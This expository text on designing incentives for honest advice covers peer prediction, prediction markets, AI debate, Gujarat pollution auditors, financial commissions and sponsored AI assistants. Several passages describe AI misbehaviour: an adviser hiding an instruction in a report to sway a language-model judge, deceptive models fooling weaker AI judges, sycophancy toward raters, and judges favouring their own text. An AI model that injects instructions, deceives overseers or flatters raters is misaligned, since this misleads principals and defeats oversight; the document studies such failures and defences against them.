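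Differential privacy is more useful when an evaluation has several stages, because checking each stage separately can miss a serious leak. Suppose the company runs two staff surveys, and each is positive half the time whatever the consultant reports. The second survey always gives the opposite result to the first if she is honest, and the same result if she lies. Her influence can't be detected from either survey alone, but if the company pays her when the surveys agree, she is paid only if she lies.

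A guarantee that covers each stage *given the results of all earlier stages* excludes this case. Once we know the first survey's result, her report determines the second, so no finite δ applies. If every stage satisfies such a guarantee, the company can add the values of δ. Four stages at 0.02 each total 0.08, just within the budget. Ghazi and Issa show that total variation can be tracked in a similar way without differential privacy. If each of k stages has a leakage of at most η whatever the earlier results were, the total is at most 1 − (1 − η)^k. For four stages with η = 0.01, the total is at most about 0.039.

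Neither guarantee ensures that the judge is right. A manager who always ruled "improved" would satisfy both perfectly, and the consultant would always answer "yes".

### Testing for leakage

A principal can test for leakage by changing only the adviser's report, with the decision and all other evidence held fixed, and comparing the judge's rulings. This is straightforward for an AI judge with two possible rulings. To measure the difference in how often it gives a particular ruling under two reports to within about 0.01, the principal would need roughly 19,000 rulings on each report. In *Bayes Security*, Chatzikokolakis, Cherubin and colleagues (2020) show that repeated trials can reliably estimate a related security measure even when nobody knows how the system works inside. The measure equals one minus the largest total variation distance between the results of any two inputs.

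Labels with more possible values take more data to test. According to *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* (2017), the number of samples needed to estimate total variation distance grows in proportion to n/log n, where n is the number of possible values. A free-text assessment would have far too many possible values to test this way, but the company needs to test only the part that determines pay.

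Differential privacy itself is harder to verify. Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, prove that no finite number of trials can confirm the strict form for a system whose workings are unknown. A ruling might break the guarantee by being extremely rare after one report and a thousand times rarer after another, yet never occur in the trials. Verifying a looser form, which tolerates a small probability of failure, can require nearly as many trials for each input as there are possible results.

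The greater difficulty is that leakage depends on the worst possible report. Comparing one pair of inputs can reveal a violation but gives only a lower bound on the leakage, as *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (2022) explains for privacy. An adviser might hide an instruction in her text that makes a language model judge rule in her favour, and tests on thousands of ordinary reports wouldn't reveal this weakness. The company can avoid this by showing the judge only a short official record. If the record contains just "yes" or "no", the company can test both possible inputs.

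Della Penna proposes gradually showing an adviser's judge more of the adviser's report while holding the decision fixed, to test whether the honesty margin falls by no more than 2Lε. The preprint reports no experimental results, so the leakage of 0.06 used here is an illustration, not an estimate for any real judge.

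## Checking advice when the outcome is late, hidden or disputed

Hiding the consultant's report from the assessor stops the consultant from influencing the ruling, but the assessor still needs a way to find out whether teamwork improved. For many questions, nobody has a way to find out the answer. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, cite a policy's causal effects, economic events in the distant future, and whether a social media post is misinformation. A principal who wants advice on such questions has to grade it against a substitute for the outcome, and advisers may then learn to match the substitute instead of the truth.

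### Paying for agreement with another adviser

Suppose a social media platform asks two people, Ana and Ben, whether a post is misleading. They answer separately, and the platform never learns the truth. One post in four looks misleading to each checker. If a post looks misleading to Ana, the chance that it looks misleading to Ben is 0.4. If it looks fine to her, that chance is 0.2.

If the platform pays Ana $10 whenever her answer matches Ben's, she can expect to earn more by hiding an unusual opinion. When a post looks misleading to her, she thinks there is still a 60% chance that Ben will call it fine, so she expects $4 for an honest answer and $6 for a false one.

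*Peer prediction* corrects this by using one adviser's opinion as evidence about another's. *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets* (Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock, 2016) adapts for its own scheme a version that pays more when advisers match on the rarer answer. With a scale of $10, Ana gets $7.50 if she and the other adviser both say "misleading", $2.50 if they both say "fine", and nothing if they disagree.

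| How the post looks to Ana | $10 for any match: honest answer | $10 for any match: false answer | Weighted payment: honest answer | Weighted payment: false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | $4.00 | $6.00 | $3.00 | $1.50 |
| Fine | $8.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $1.50 |

If Ben is honest, Ana now does best to be honest too, whatever she sees. This holds only if the platform knows how often posts look misleading, and if Ana thinks a post is more likely to look misleading to Ben when it looks misleading to her.

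But both checkers can also always say "misleading" without reading anything. They then earn $7.50 each, compared with an average of $2.25 each when both are honest, and neither gains by being the only one to change. Economists call this an *uninformative equilibrium*. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge that such equilibria may pay better than the honest one.

The usual remedy is to compare answers across many similar tasks. For example, the platform could pay Ana $10 if she and Ben agree about the same post, and deduct $10 if her answer on one post matches his on a different post. Honest checkers agree 70 per cent of the time on the same post and 62.5 per cent on different posts, so they earn 75 cents on average, while checkers who always give the same answer earn nothing.

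Ana and Ben could still coordinate on something irrelevant that varies between posts. If a quarter of headlines end in a question mark and they call exactly those posts misleading, they always agree when they rate the same post and earn $3.75 each. This pays five times as much as honesty and takes less work. Comparing more posts won't expose them, because their answers are correlated.

### Arbiters who have bet on the answer

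The people who check the outcome may also have a stake in the answer. Freeman and colleagues consider online prediction markets where no central authority announces results. Traders bet on an event, and a group of arbiters then votes on whether it happened. Some of the arbiters may have placed bets themselves.

Their first change is to make each share in a bet pay the fraction of arbiters who vote "yes", so no single vote can decide whether it pays $1 or nothing. If there are ten arbiters and Ana holds 100 shares in "misleading", voting "yes" when the post looks fine to her raises the value of her shares by $10 but costs her only 50 cents under the weighted payment above.

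A lie would cost her $1.50 if the post looked misleading. The gap between the two costs can be large. In one of Freeman and colleagues' examples, a tenth of arbiters read only news sources that always put one candidate ahead, and another tenth read only sources that always put the other ahead. If the market expects 89 per cent to vote "yes", an arbiter who sees evidence for "yes" can raise that estimate to at most 90 per cent, so she loses little by voting "no". To avoid this, Freeman and colleagues set the weights using 0.3, the midpoint of the two chances that a colleague says "misleading" (0.4 and 0.2). A match then pays $7 for "misleading" and $3 for "fine", and a lie costs Ana $1 either way.

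The platform must multiply these payments by ten to outweigh the $10 from her shares. A match then pays $70 or $30, so ten arbiters could cost up to $700 in total. Hiring twenty would halve each one's influence and the payment each one needs, leaving the total unchanged. The total is lower for clearer questions. If arbiters almost always agreed, as they would about who won a basketball final, about $100 would be enough.

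A trading fee can cover the cost. It also stops arbiters from buying huge numbers of very cheap shares, because with a 5 per cent fee the price can't fall much below 5 cents. Freeman and colleagues calculate that a fee of about 5 per cent is enough for a clear question if each person trades once and no arbiter accounts for more than 2 per cent of the money at risk. The limit on each arbiter's share is lower for less clear questions. The platform must also verify that the arbiters are different people, and it should choose them after trading closes so that nobody can buy shares in a result they know they will help to decide.

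### Letting a later forecast stand in for the truth

Srinivasan and colleagues propose that advisers revise a public forecast one at a time, as in Hanson's market, and that the last forecast serve as the outcome. After each report the market closes with a small fixed probability. Suppose the final forecast is r, and an adviser had moved the public forecast of an event from q₀ to q₁. She earns

r log(q₁/q₀) + (1 − r) log((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)).

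This is what she would earn on average from an ordinary logarithmic market if the event happened with probability r. If payments are scaled by $1,000 and she raises the forecast from 0.5 to 0.6, she earns about $100 if the final forecast is 0.8 and loses about $100 if it is 0.3.

An adviser can earn more by exaggerating because later advisers read her report. Suppose her evidence justifies a forecast of 0.6, but she could plausibly have had evidence that justified 0.8. She claims 0.8, and only one more adviser reports, with independent evidence that is right 70 per cent of the time. That adviser believes her, so the final forecast will average 0.78. The exaggeration earns her $163, while an honest report would have earned $20.

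If ten such advisers follow her, their evidence largely outweighs hers, so the final forecast averages 0.66 and the same lie earns her only $2. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an adviser's best strategy once enough independent information separates her from the final forecast. The last few advisers are too close to it, so they get a flat fee. If the required gap is ten reports and the market has a 1 per cent chance of closing after each one, an adviser has about a 10 per cent chance of getting the flat fee, and she can't tell beforehand whether she will.

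Hiding the adviser's report from the people who set the final forecast would create a different problem. She would hedge towards what someone without her evidence would believe, because their forecast is likely to be closer to that than to her own view.

This scheme deals better with the uninformative equilibrium, because advisers who all repeat the opening forecast don't improve it and so earn nothing. But it assumes a lot about the advisers, who must share the same starting beliefs, reason perfectly from one another's reports, be indifferent to risk and have evidence that is independent given the truth. Ten advisers who had all read the same newspaper article wouldn't have independent evidence, so their reports wouldn't cancel anything out. One person posing as ten could also use her later reports to score her first one.

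*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) compares a market that pays out without a real result to a bubble, since nothing outside it gives the shares a value. In one apparent success, traders correctly predicted 75 per cent of attempts to replicate scientific findings, and the organisers settled the bets at final prices because the replications were taking too long. But the traders had expected real results to decide their pay, so their accuracy is weak evidence about markets that never have any. Srinivasan and colleagues themselves call experimental tests the most important next step.

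### Paying for reasons

Overlapping evidence also causes trouble when outcomes are visible. Suppose two advisers each move from 0.5 to 0.8 after seeing some evidence. A principal who combines their forecasts should believe about 0.94 if the evidence is independent, but only 0.8 if both advisers read the same memo. She can't tell which case she is in from the forecasts alone, but she could from an explanation.

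*Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to estimate how much is lost when advisers with overlapping evidence give forecasts without explanations. If the correlation between any two advisers' evidence is one half, an unlimited number of these forecasts is worth no more than forecasts from two independent advisers. Explanations can raise this limit, depending on how much new information each adviser brings. In one case covered by the paper's formula, the limit with explanations is about 2.7 independent advisers.

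Explaining a forecast takes work, and an adviser has no reason to do it if everyone will believe her forecast anyway. In one scheme, a supervisor reads the advisers' reports and makes a forecast after each one. Once the outcome is known, the principal pays the supervisor for accuracy and pays each adviser for how much her report improved the supervisor's forecast. The supervisor promises to ignore any forecast that comes without reasons. This promise may be hard to keep, because the supervisor would score better by using a well-informed adviser's forecast even if it came without reasons.

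The scheme gives advisers a strict incentive to state their true forecasts, but only a weak one to give their true reasons. An adviser who learned of a delay from a private phone call could attribute it to a port strike instead. If both explanations justify a forecast of 0.8, she is paid the same for either. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest also rewarding her for the accuracy of the supervisor's later forecasts, which would be worse if the next adviser mistakenly treated the strike as separate news.

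### Markets that buy evidence

In a theoretical preprint, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, let people sell evidence with or without a forecast. They again start from the logarithmic market, but the scale of the payments, β, shrinks as good evidence accumulates. Someone who moves the forecast for the eventual outcome from q₀ to q₁, while her evidence lowers the scale from β₀ to β₁, receives

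β₁ log q₁ − β₀ log q₀.

If the forecast is 0.5 and her evidence lowers β from $1,000 to $900, she earns $69 whatever the outcome, without changing the forecast. At a forecast of 0.9, the same evidence would earn her about $33 on average. The market therefore pays most for evidence when the forecast is most uncertain, and it pays even people who don't want to gamble.

When no outside result will ever arrive, the evidence is used to settle the bets. Hossain and colleagues apply this to bets on which AI model is better at a task. Each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer, and it supports every model that answers correctly. After, say, 1,000 questions, a lottery picks the winning model, with better odds for models that answered more questions correctly.

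The lottery limits what a trader can gain by hiding questions that count against the model she favours. Suppose there are two models and she holds 50 of the 1,000 test questions. The lottery can be set so that withholding questions changes either model's chance of winning by at most 2.5 percentage points, but then a model that answers 80 per cent of the questions correctly beats one that answers 60 per cent correctly only 55 per cent of the time. A lottery that favoured the better model more strongly would raise this to 88 per cent, but it would also raise the limit on her influence to 25 points. Hossain and colleagues point out that the principal can ignore the lottery and look at the test results if traders have submitted all their evidence.

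Someone must also reject questions that are wrong, irrelevant or duplicated. Hossain and colleagues give this job to an AI judge. Peer prediction isn't suitable because the checkers may be traders. A checker who has already bet would approve only evidence that favours her side, and one who plans to bet later would reject all evidence, since each accepted item shrinks the payments still on offer. Traders can put up money to bid for the right to challenge a ruling, and they lose it if the judge upholds the ruling after reading their written objection. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the judge remains "a centralized point of failure".

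For events with a visible outcome, one proposal is to measure the quality of evidence by how far it moves the AI judge's forecast. This assumes that only good evidence moves the judge. The measure adds up movements in either direction, so a trader who moved the forecast from 0.5 to 0.8 with a misleading document and back to 0.5 with a correction would get credit for both.

### Grading written advice

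Most advice is prose, but a principal can have a language model turn a report into a list of claims with probabilities, then pay the adviser for each claim using a proper scoring rule. Della Penna adds that human readers should still see unsupported persuasive language, but that it should not enter the official record.

Converting the adviser's words into probabilities gives her new ways to earn money. If the software reads "there is a real possibility of delay" as a probability of one half, she earns $750 for that sentence under the $1,000 Brier contract whether or not there is a delay. She can earn more by filling her report with such sentences. The principal could pay only for improvement over a standard forecast, as in Hanson's market, or let her state the numbers herself.

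Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, avoid the conversion by applying peer prediction directly to text. Several language models answer a question. Another model, which they call the expert, estimates how likely each answer is, first without help and then after reading one of the other answers. The model that wrote the helpful answer earns

log(probability after reading it) − log(probability before).

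If Ana honestly says "misleading", the expert's probability that Ben will say the same rises from 0.25 to 0.4. She earns 0.47 if he does and loses 0.22 if he doesn't, so she gains about 0.05 on average. If she falsely says "fine", she loses about 0.05 on average. If everyone always gave the same answer, an expert who knew this could predict Ben's answer without hers, so she would earn nothing.

Qiu and colleagues reason that a well-informed answer helps to predict a poorly informed one, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. They report a proof that, if all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, honest answers form an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward. They also prove an approximate version for models whose beliefs differ, but it requires a large and varied pool. Their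 formula requires about 1,500 participants and the same number of experts when there are four possible answers, moderate disagreement, a tolerated gain from lying of 0.1 on the logarithmic scale and a 5 per cent risk of failure.

Their training experiment used far fewer participants, four copies of one model with 8 billion parameters. They took a model that earlier training had made deceptive and trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, each with one answer that scored well under peer prediction and one that scored badly. This restored most of the truthfulness the model had lost. The expert that produced the scores had 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the model, and no special training.

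The result is encouraging for principals who know less than their advisers, but the score measures only what the answers have in common. Models trained on the same books may share a false belief, and each one's error would then help predict the others'. They may also share turns of phrase, which would help an expert predict an answer's wording whether or not the answer was true.

### Advice graded by the person it persuaded

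Developers often train language models on human ratings. A person reads an answer and approves or disapproves, and training makes approved answers more likely. The reader's approval is the evaluation label, and the answer itself is usually the reader's main evidence for judging it.

Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly. Raters approve 80 per cent of its correct answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones, so its average approval is 60 per cent. If training teaches it to make wrong answers sound more convincing, and raters now approve 60 per cent of them, its average approval rises to 70 per cent. A developer who looked only at the ratings would think the model had improved, although it still answers half of its questions correctly.

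A model can also win approval by agreeing with the person who asked, which researchers call *sycophancy*. Someone who shows a chatbot a flawed business plan may approve of praise more often than criticism, and won't find out for a year that the plan was flawed. A model that calls the plan sound is pandering to its judge, like the consultant whose manager always saw improvement. Qiu and colleagues cite 2023 research on sycophancy towards human overseers and 2024 work showing models exploiting human oversight in realistic settings.

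The scheme in *Tell Me Why* also rewards advisers for changing someone's mind, but only if the change brings the forecast closer to what happens. An adviser who persuades the supervisor to move from 0.5 to 0.9 loses money if the event doesn't occur. This protection depends on seeing the outcome. If nobody will see it, the principal could at least ask for ratings from people who have worked on the question without reading the model's answer.

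### Advice graded by another model

An AI judge is cheaper than a human rater and can grade far more answers, but its grades can be biased. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models acting as judges favour text they wrote themselves, and linked this causally to their ability to recognise it. Della Penna treats this as a source of leakage that can persist even when a principal uses separate model calls for writing and judging. An adviser who knew which model would grade her report could have that model rewrite it, which might raise her grade without improving her advice.

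A judge may also know too little to assess the advice. Qiu and colleagues compared their peer prediction score with AI judges on questions from 85 fields, using models with between 135 million and 405 billion parameters. When deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the size of the judge, its verdicts were worse than random guesses, presumably because the larger models' false answers persuaded it more than honest ones did.

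Peer prediction worked better the weaker the expert was relative to the models it scored, and it still worked when those models were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Using more participants or more experts also made it more resistant to deception. The expert only has to judge whether one answer makes another easier to predict, not which answer is right. A false answer that sounds authoritative may do little to improve that prediction.

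### Paying a second model to find the faults

A principal with a weak judge can hire a second adviser to help the judge. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed for AI systems in 2018, two models defend opposing answers, each attacks the other's case, and a judge picks the winner. The payments are zero-sum, as Maria and Tom's were, but they depend on the judge's decision instead of a delivery that shows who was more accurate. The scheme therefore depends on whether it is easier to expose a fault than to hide one.

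Suppose a company has 4,096 invoices and its auditor has time to check only one. One model gives the correct total and a second overstates it. The auditor asks the second model for a subtotal for each half of the pile. If its total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong too, and the first model identifies that half. They repeat the process on the disputed half, and after twelve rounds only one invoice remains. The auditor checks that invoice to find out which model's total was wrong.

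The theoretical guarantee generalises this example. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can check only short calculations can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE, which computer scientists believe contains problems far too hard for the judge to solve alone. The honest debater wins because every false claim rests on some smaller false claim, and the other debater can't defend them all.

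The guarantee requires the judge to rule correctly on the last step. If the loser pays the winner $1,000 and the judge sides with the honest debater 70 per cent of the time, the honest debater expects to gain $400. If eloquence sways the judge enough to reduce that rate to 45 per cent, the honest debater expects to lose $100, and raising the prize increases the expected loss.

The honest debater must also be able to find the error. With invoices, it can do this by adding up both halves. In a long scientific argument, it may be sure that the conclusion is false without knowing which of 4,096 steps is wrong. If there is only one error and the debater has to guess which half contains it in each of the twelve rounds, it will reach the faulty step in one debate out of 4,096 on average. In the others, the judge will check a step that is sound.

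## What happened when advisers' and auditors' pay was changed

Most of the results so far are theorems or simulations. Governments and researchers have also changed the incentives of working auditors and advisers, usually more crudely than the theory recommends. They have changed who hires auditors, banned commissions, or required advisers to disclose them. The strongest evidence comes from a randomised experiment on pollution auditors in India.

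### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat is a fast-growing industrial state with three of India's five most polluted rivers. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, samples the plant's waste water and boiler emissions, and sends the readings to the plant and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, as audited companies do almost everywhere.

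The Gujarat High Court, which set up the system, added safeguards against the conflict of interest. Audit teams need four qualified members and must renew their certificate every two years. An audit firm can't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off auditors who file inaccurate reports.

Low audit prices were a sign that the safeguards weren't working. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) estimate that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and both plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, auditors can't have been taking all the required samples. In a companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the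 response of polluting firms* (2013), they add that many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their audit business because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that needed an audit from a private firm. A random draw left 240 plants under the old rules and put 233 under new ones, which differed in four ways:

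- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges took a random fifth of the readings again. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges' readings. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the more accurate half 52,500, so the average stayed at 45,000.

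The colleges' readings were used to judge the auditor's report, which could not influence them. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors or passing the readings to the regulator. The researchers could then compare reports with actual pollution in both groups.

### False reports and emissions

The legal limit for dust and soot from a boiler was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met it, and 73 per cent of their readings were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The colleges found only 19 per cent of readings in that range and 59 per cent above the limit, so the clustering could not be explained by plants cleaning up only as much as the law required. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had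 reported. This is consistent with auditors inventing figures just below the limit, which saves the cost of measuring at clean plants as well as dirty ones.

The next table compares the two groups. The third row gives the share of readings that auditors reported as legal minus the share that the colleges found to be legal, across all the air and water pollutants compared. The last row gives the average understatement in *standard deviations*, a unit based on how much the colleges' own readings varied.

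| | Plant hires and pays | Random assignment, central pay and re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings reported just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings the colleges found there | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of readings reported as legal | 29 points | 5 points |
| Average understatement of pollution | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The reform removed about 80 per cent of the false reports of compliance and 70 per cent of the understatement, but auditors still reported too many dust readings just below the limit.

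To test whether better auditors had simply signed up for the new scheme, Duflo and colleagues looked at audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once (9 in the first year and 15 in the second). These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a pollution reading within the legal limit at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Comparing the firms' reports with the colleges' readings gives a result in the same direction, but it is too imprecise to be conclusive by itself. The firms evidently knew how to measure pollution and chose not to when the plant was the customer.

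About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, that would be a drop of roughly 43 milligrams per litre, where the legal limit is 30. The fall came mainly from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

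A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the estimated fall in pollution. The estimate shrinks to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues cap the top 1 per cent of readings, although they argue that the extreme readings are genuine because the same plants had polluted heavily before. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

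Both facts fit how the regulator punished plants. Plants that exceeded the limit by less than half faced a closure warning or disconnection from their utilities in under 10 per cent of cases, while plants at more than ten times the limit faced them in over 70 per cent. So only the dirtiest plants risked much from an honest audit, and these were the plants that cut their pollution.

A second experiment, on an overlapping group of plants, shows how important that last step is. The researchers hired recently retired staff of the regulator to make extra visits, which roughly doubled inspections from two to four a year. In a preliminary analysis in the companion report, Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator cited more plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. They suggest this was because several steps still separated an inspection from a penalty.

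### Which parts of the package worked

The researchers introduced the reforms as a package because 473 plants were too few to test each part separately. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee or the re-checks.

The accuracy bonus began only in the second year, so the timing offers some evidence about its effect. Reported pollution under the new rules fell during the first year, presumably because plants were cleaning up. It then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, while reports under the old rules stayed flat. The most likely explanation is that auditors became more honest, but this comparison isn't randomised, and another change affecting the same plants at the same time could also explain the jump.

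The evidence for the re-checks is weaker. When the colleges began visiting plants under the old rules, auditors whose work the colleges had recently re-checked started to report more accurately at those plants. Duflo and colleagues think these auditors had realised that any plant could now be re-checked.

Higher pay alone probably did little to make auditors more honest. Firms working under both sets of rules were more honest only at plants under the new rules, even though they had the extra income when they visited other plants too. The higher pay may have made the re-checks more effective by giving auditors more to lose if the regulator struck them off.

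Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still sell the plant a false report. Without random assignment, an auditor whose work is re-checked still gains from a reputation for leniency, because plants rehire lenient auditors. An assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling will skip it. This argument agrees with the theory above, in which removing one reason to lie often leaves another, but it is not an experimental finding.

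The package cost society about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on cleaner equipment, and Duflo and colleagues put the benefits of lower pollution at $7,300. They call these numbers "far from definitive". Their data cover only two years, and they warn that auditors might eventually strike deals with the people who re-check them. The colleges' readings would then no longer be an independent check on the auditors' reports, and the principal would have to check the colleges' work too.

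### Commissions on investments

An auditor in Gujarat had an interest in what the plant thought of the report, whereas a financial adviser who earns commission has an interest in what the client does with the advice. The adviser's problem is the same as in the example of the mayor's forecaster and the banquet hall.

In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained actors to ask advisers for help with their savings. Some of the actors' portfolios contained mistakes that an adviser could profit from, such as chasing funds that had recently done well. Others ran against the adviser's interests, such as a diversified portfolio of index funds, which track the market and charge very little. The advisers encouraged the return-chasing. They also steered clients towards actively managed funds with higher fees, even when the client already had a sound, cheap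 portfolio.

The study varied the client's portfolio, not the adviser's pay, so it can't prove that fees caused the bad advice, though fees would explain the pattern. In a statement to Congress, Schoar said that where customers know little about finance, honest advisers may struggle to compete with those who exaggerate. Gujarat's best auditors had left the market for a similar reason.

Sales of *variable annuities* provide evidence on what happens when the incentive changes. These insurance contracts invest a customer's savings and can later pay an income in retirement. Insurers typically pay brokers more for selling the more expensive ones. Egan, Ge and Tang (2022) estimate in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* that sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'.

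In April 2015 the US Department of Labor proposed that brokers who advise on retirement accounts should have a *fiduciary duty*, a legal obligation to act in the client's interest. According to InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities*, sales of all variable annuities fell by 19 per cent over the following year, from $32 billion a quarter to $26 billion, while sales of those with high expenses fell by 52 per cent. Brokers and insurers changed their behaviour because they expected the rule, which the department did not finalise until April 2016. A federal appeals court struck it down in 2018.

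The proposal applied to the whole country, so there is no unaffected group to compare these totals with, and the market might have shrunk anyway. But a general decline would not by itself explain why expensive products lost so much more than the rest.

*Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, by Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, compares brokers on opposite sides of American state borders. States differ in whether their courts hold brokers to a fiduciary duty, so brokers near a border may sell the same annuities under different law. The duty raised the risk-adjusted return on the annuities that clients bought by about a quarter of a percentage point a year, or about $250 a year on savings of $100,000.

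Britain banned commissions, whereas a fiduciary duty leaves them in place and makes it riskier for advisers to act on them. From the end of 2012, under a reform called the Retail Distribution Review, investment companies could no longer pay advisers for recommending their products, and clients had to pay for advice themselves. The consultancy Europe Economics reviewed the results for the British regulator in 2014. It found that sales of products that had paid high commissions had fallen, and that product charges had dropped by at least the amount of the old commissions, although some clients were paying more for advice.

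This comparison was between the years before and after the ban, and markets and technology were also changing, so the ban may not be the only cause of the differences. The ban also made the price of advice visible, and some people didn't want to pay it. In 2016 the government's Financial Advice Market Review concluded that face-to-face advice was often poor value for people with small sums to invest. Commissions had let those people get advice, good or bad, without an explicit bill.

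### Advisers who follow their own advice

These studies suggest that advisers recommend expensive funds because they earn more from them. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) tested this explanation in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, using the records of more than 4,000 Canadian advisers and their clients, including records of the advisers' own investments.

Most of the advisers invested their own money the way they advised their clients to, which suggests that they believed their own advice. They traded often, chased past returns and held expensive, actively managed funds. After fees, their portfolios trailed suitable benchmarks by about 3 per cent a year, much like their clients'. They kept holding these funds after they left the industry and had no clients to impress, so they probably hadn't bought them only to look sincere.

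An adviser who believes a bad fund is good will recommend it under any payment scheme that makes her report what she believes, including proper scores and compensation rules. Cancelling her commission would not change her advice either. A principal who graded her forecasts would at least find out that she was wrong and could stop listening to her. A payment that rewards research might also lead her to discover the mistake herself.

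Despite this finding, commissions may still be partly to blame. An industry that pays people to sell active funds will tend to attract and keep those who believe in them, and its training may encourage the belief. The finding is also consistent with the evidence from annuities, since a broker can be wrong about annuities in general and still choose the one with the larger commission. But it means that a principal can't infer bad faith from bad advice. The Canadian advisers made the same mistakes when nobody was paying them, which suggests that they believed their own advice. Honest error can't be the main explanation in Gujarat, where the same firms reported differently depending on who hired them.

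### Telling the client about the conflict

Disclosing an adviser's stake is cheaper than changing anyone's pay, and regulators often prefer it. The theory partly supports this preference, because a principal who knows the stake can discount the advice or offset the stake with a payment to the adviser.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Volunteers guessed the value of the coins in a jar seen briefly from a distance, and they earned more for accurate guesses. Each received a suggestion from an adviser who had studied the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high. For about half of the second group, the adviser's incentive was disclosed to the person guessing.

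| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guess | about $16 | about $14 |
| High guess, not disclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| High guess, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

Disclosure made people more suspicious, and they marked the advice down by about $6 instead of $3. But advisers who knew about the disclosure raised their suggestions by $4. The guesses ended up higher and less accurate than without disclosure, and the advisers earned more. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated both because they expected people to discount their advice and because they felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

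These were small sums in a laboratory, and the guessers had little chance to learn how much to discount the advice. Professional investors who deal with biased analysts every week might do much better.

In later experiments on face-to-face advice, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013, *The Burden of Disclosure*) found that people trusted an adviser less after she disclosed a conflict of interest but felt more pressure to follow her advice, because rejecting it now looked like accusing her of dishonesty. The pressure eased when a third party disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

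Disclosure worked better when advisers could avoid the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept an incentive that would bias them. Those who would have to disclose it tended to turn it down so that they could report having no conflict. This suggests that disclosure helps most when it influences which income advisers accept before they give advice, which it can't do for a broker whose employer sets her commission.

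### Assistants with a sponsor

An AI assistant that recommends products can have the same conflict as a broker, because the company that runs it may earn money from the sellers. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American users of its free and cheapest paid versions. It promised to label the advertisements, separate them from the answers and not let them influence what the assistant recommends. The next month Anthropic announced that its assistant, Claude, would have no advertisements.

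OpenAI's promise amounts to separating the adviser from its employer. If the company keeps it, a hotel can buy space under an answer about hotels but can't buy a place in the answer. Separating advertisements from answers doesn't remove the company's stake in how long people talk to the assistant and how often they ask about things they might buy.

Users can't easily check the promise themselves. Tang and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that worked personalised product advertisements into its replies and tested it on 179 people. Participants struggled to notice the advertisements and preferred the replies that contained them, so their approval would have been a poor safeguard, as it is against sycophancy. A label in the interface didn't help much because participants tended not to click on it.

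A tester with access to the system has an advantage over the actors who visited financial advisers, because she can ask the same question thousands of times, change only which seller is paying, and count how often the assistant recommends each product. This is the leakage test described earlier, with a sponsor's money in place of an adviser's report. An outsider who sees only the finished answers can't run this test unless the company lets her vary the sponsor.

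### Who hires the auditors of AI developers

Some advisers report on AI systems. Before releasing a powerful model, a developer may ask an outside evaluator whether the model could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. A worrying answer could delay a product worth billions of dollars, so the developer has much more at stake in the report than the fee it pays.

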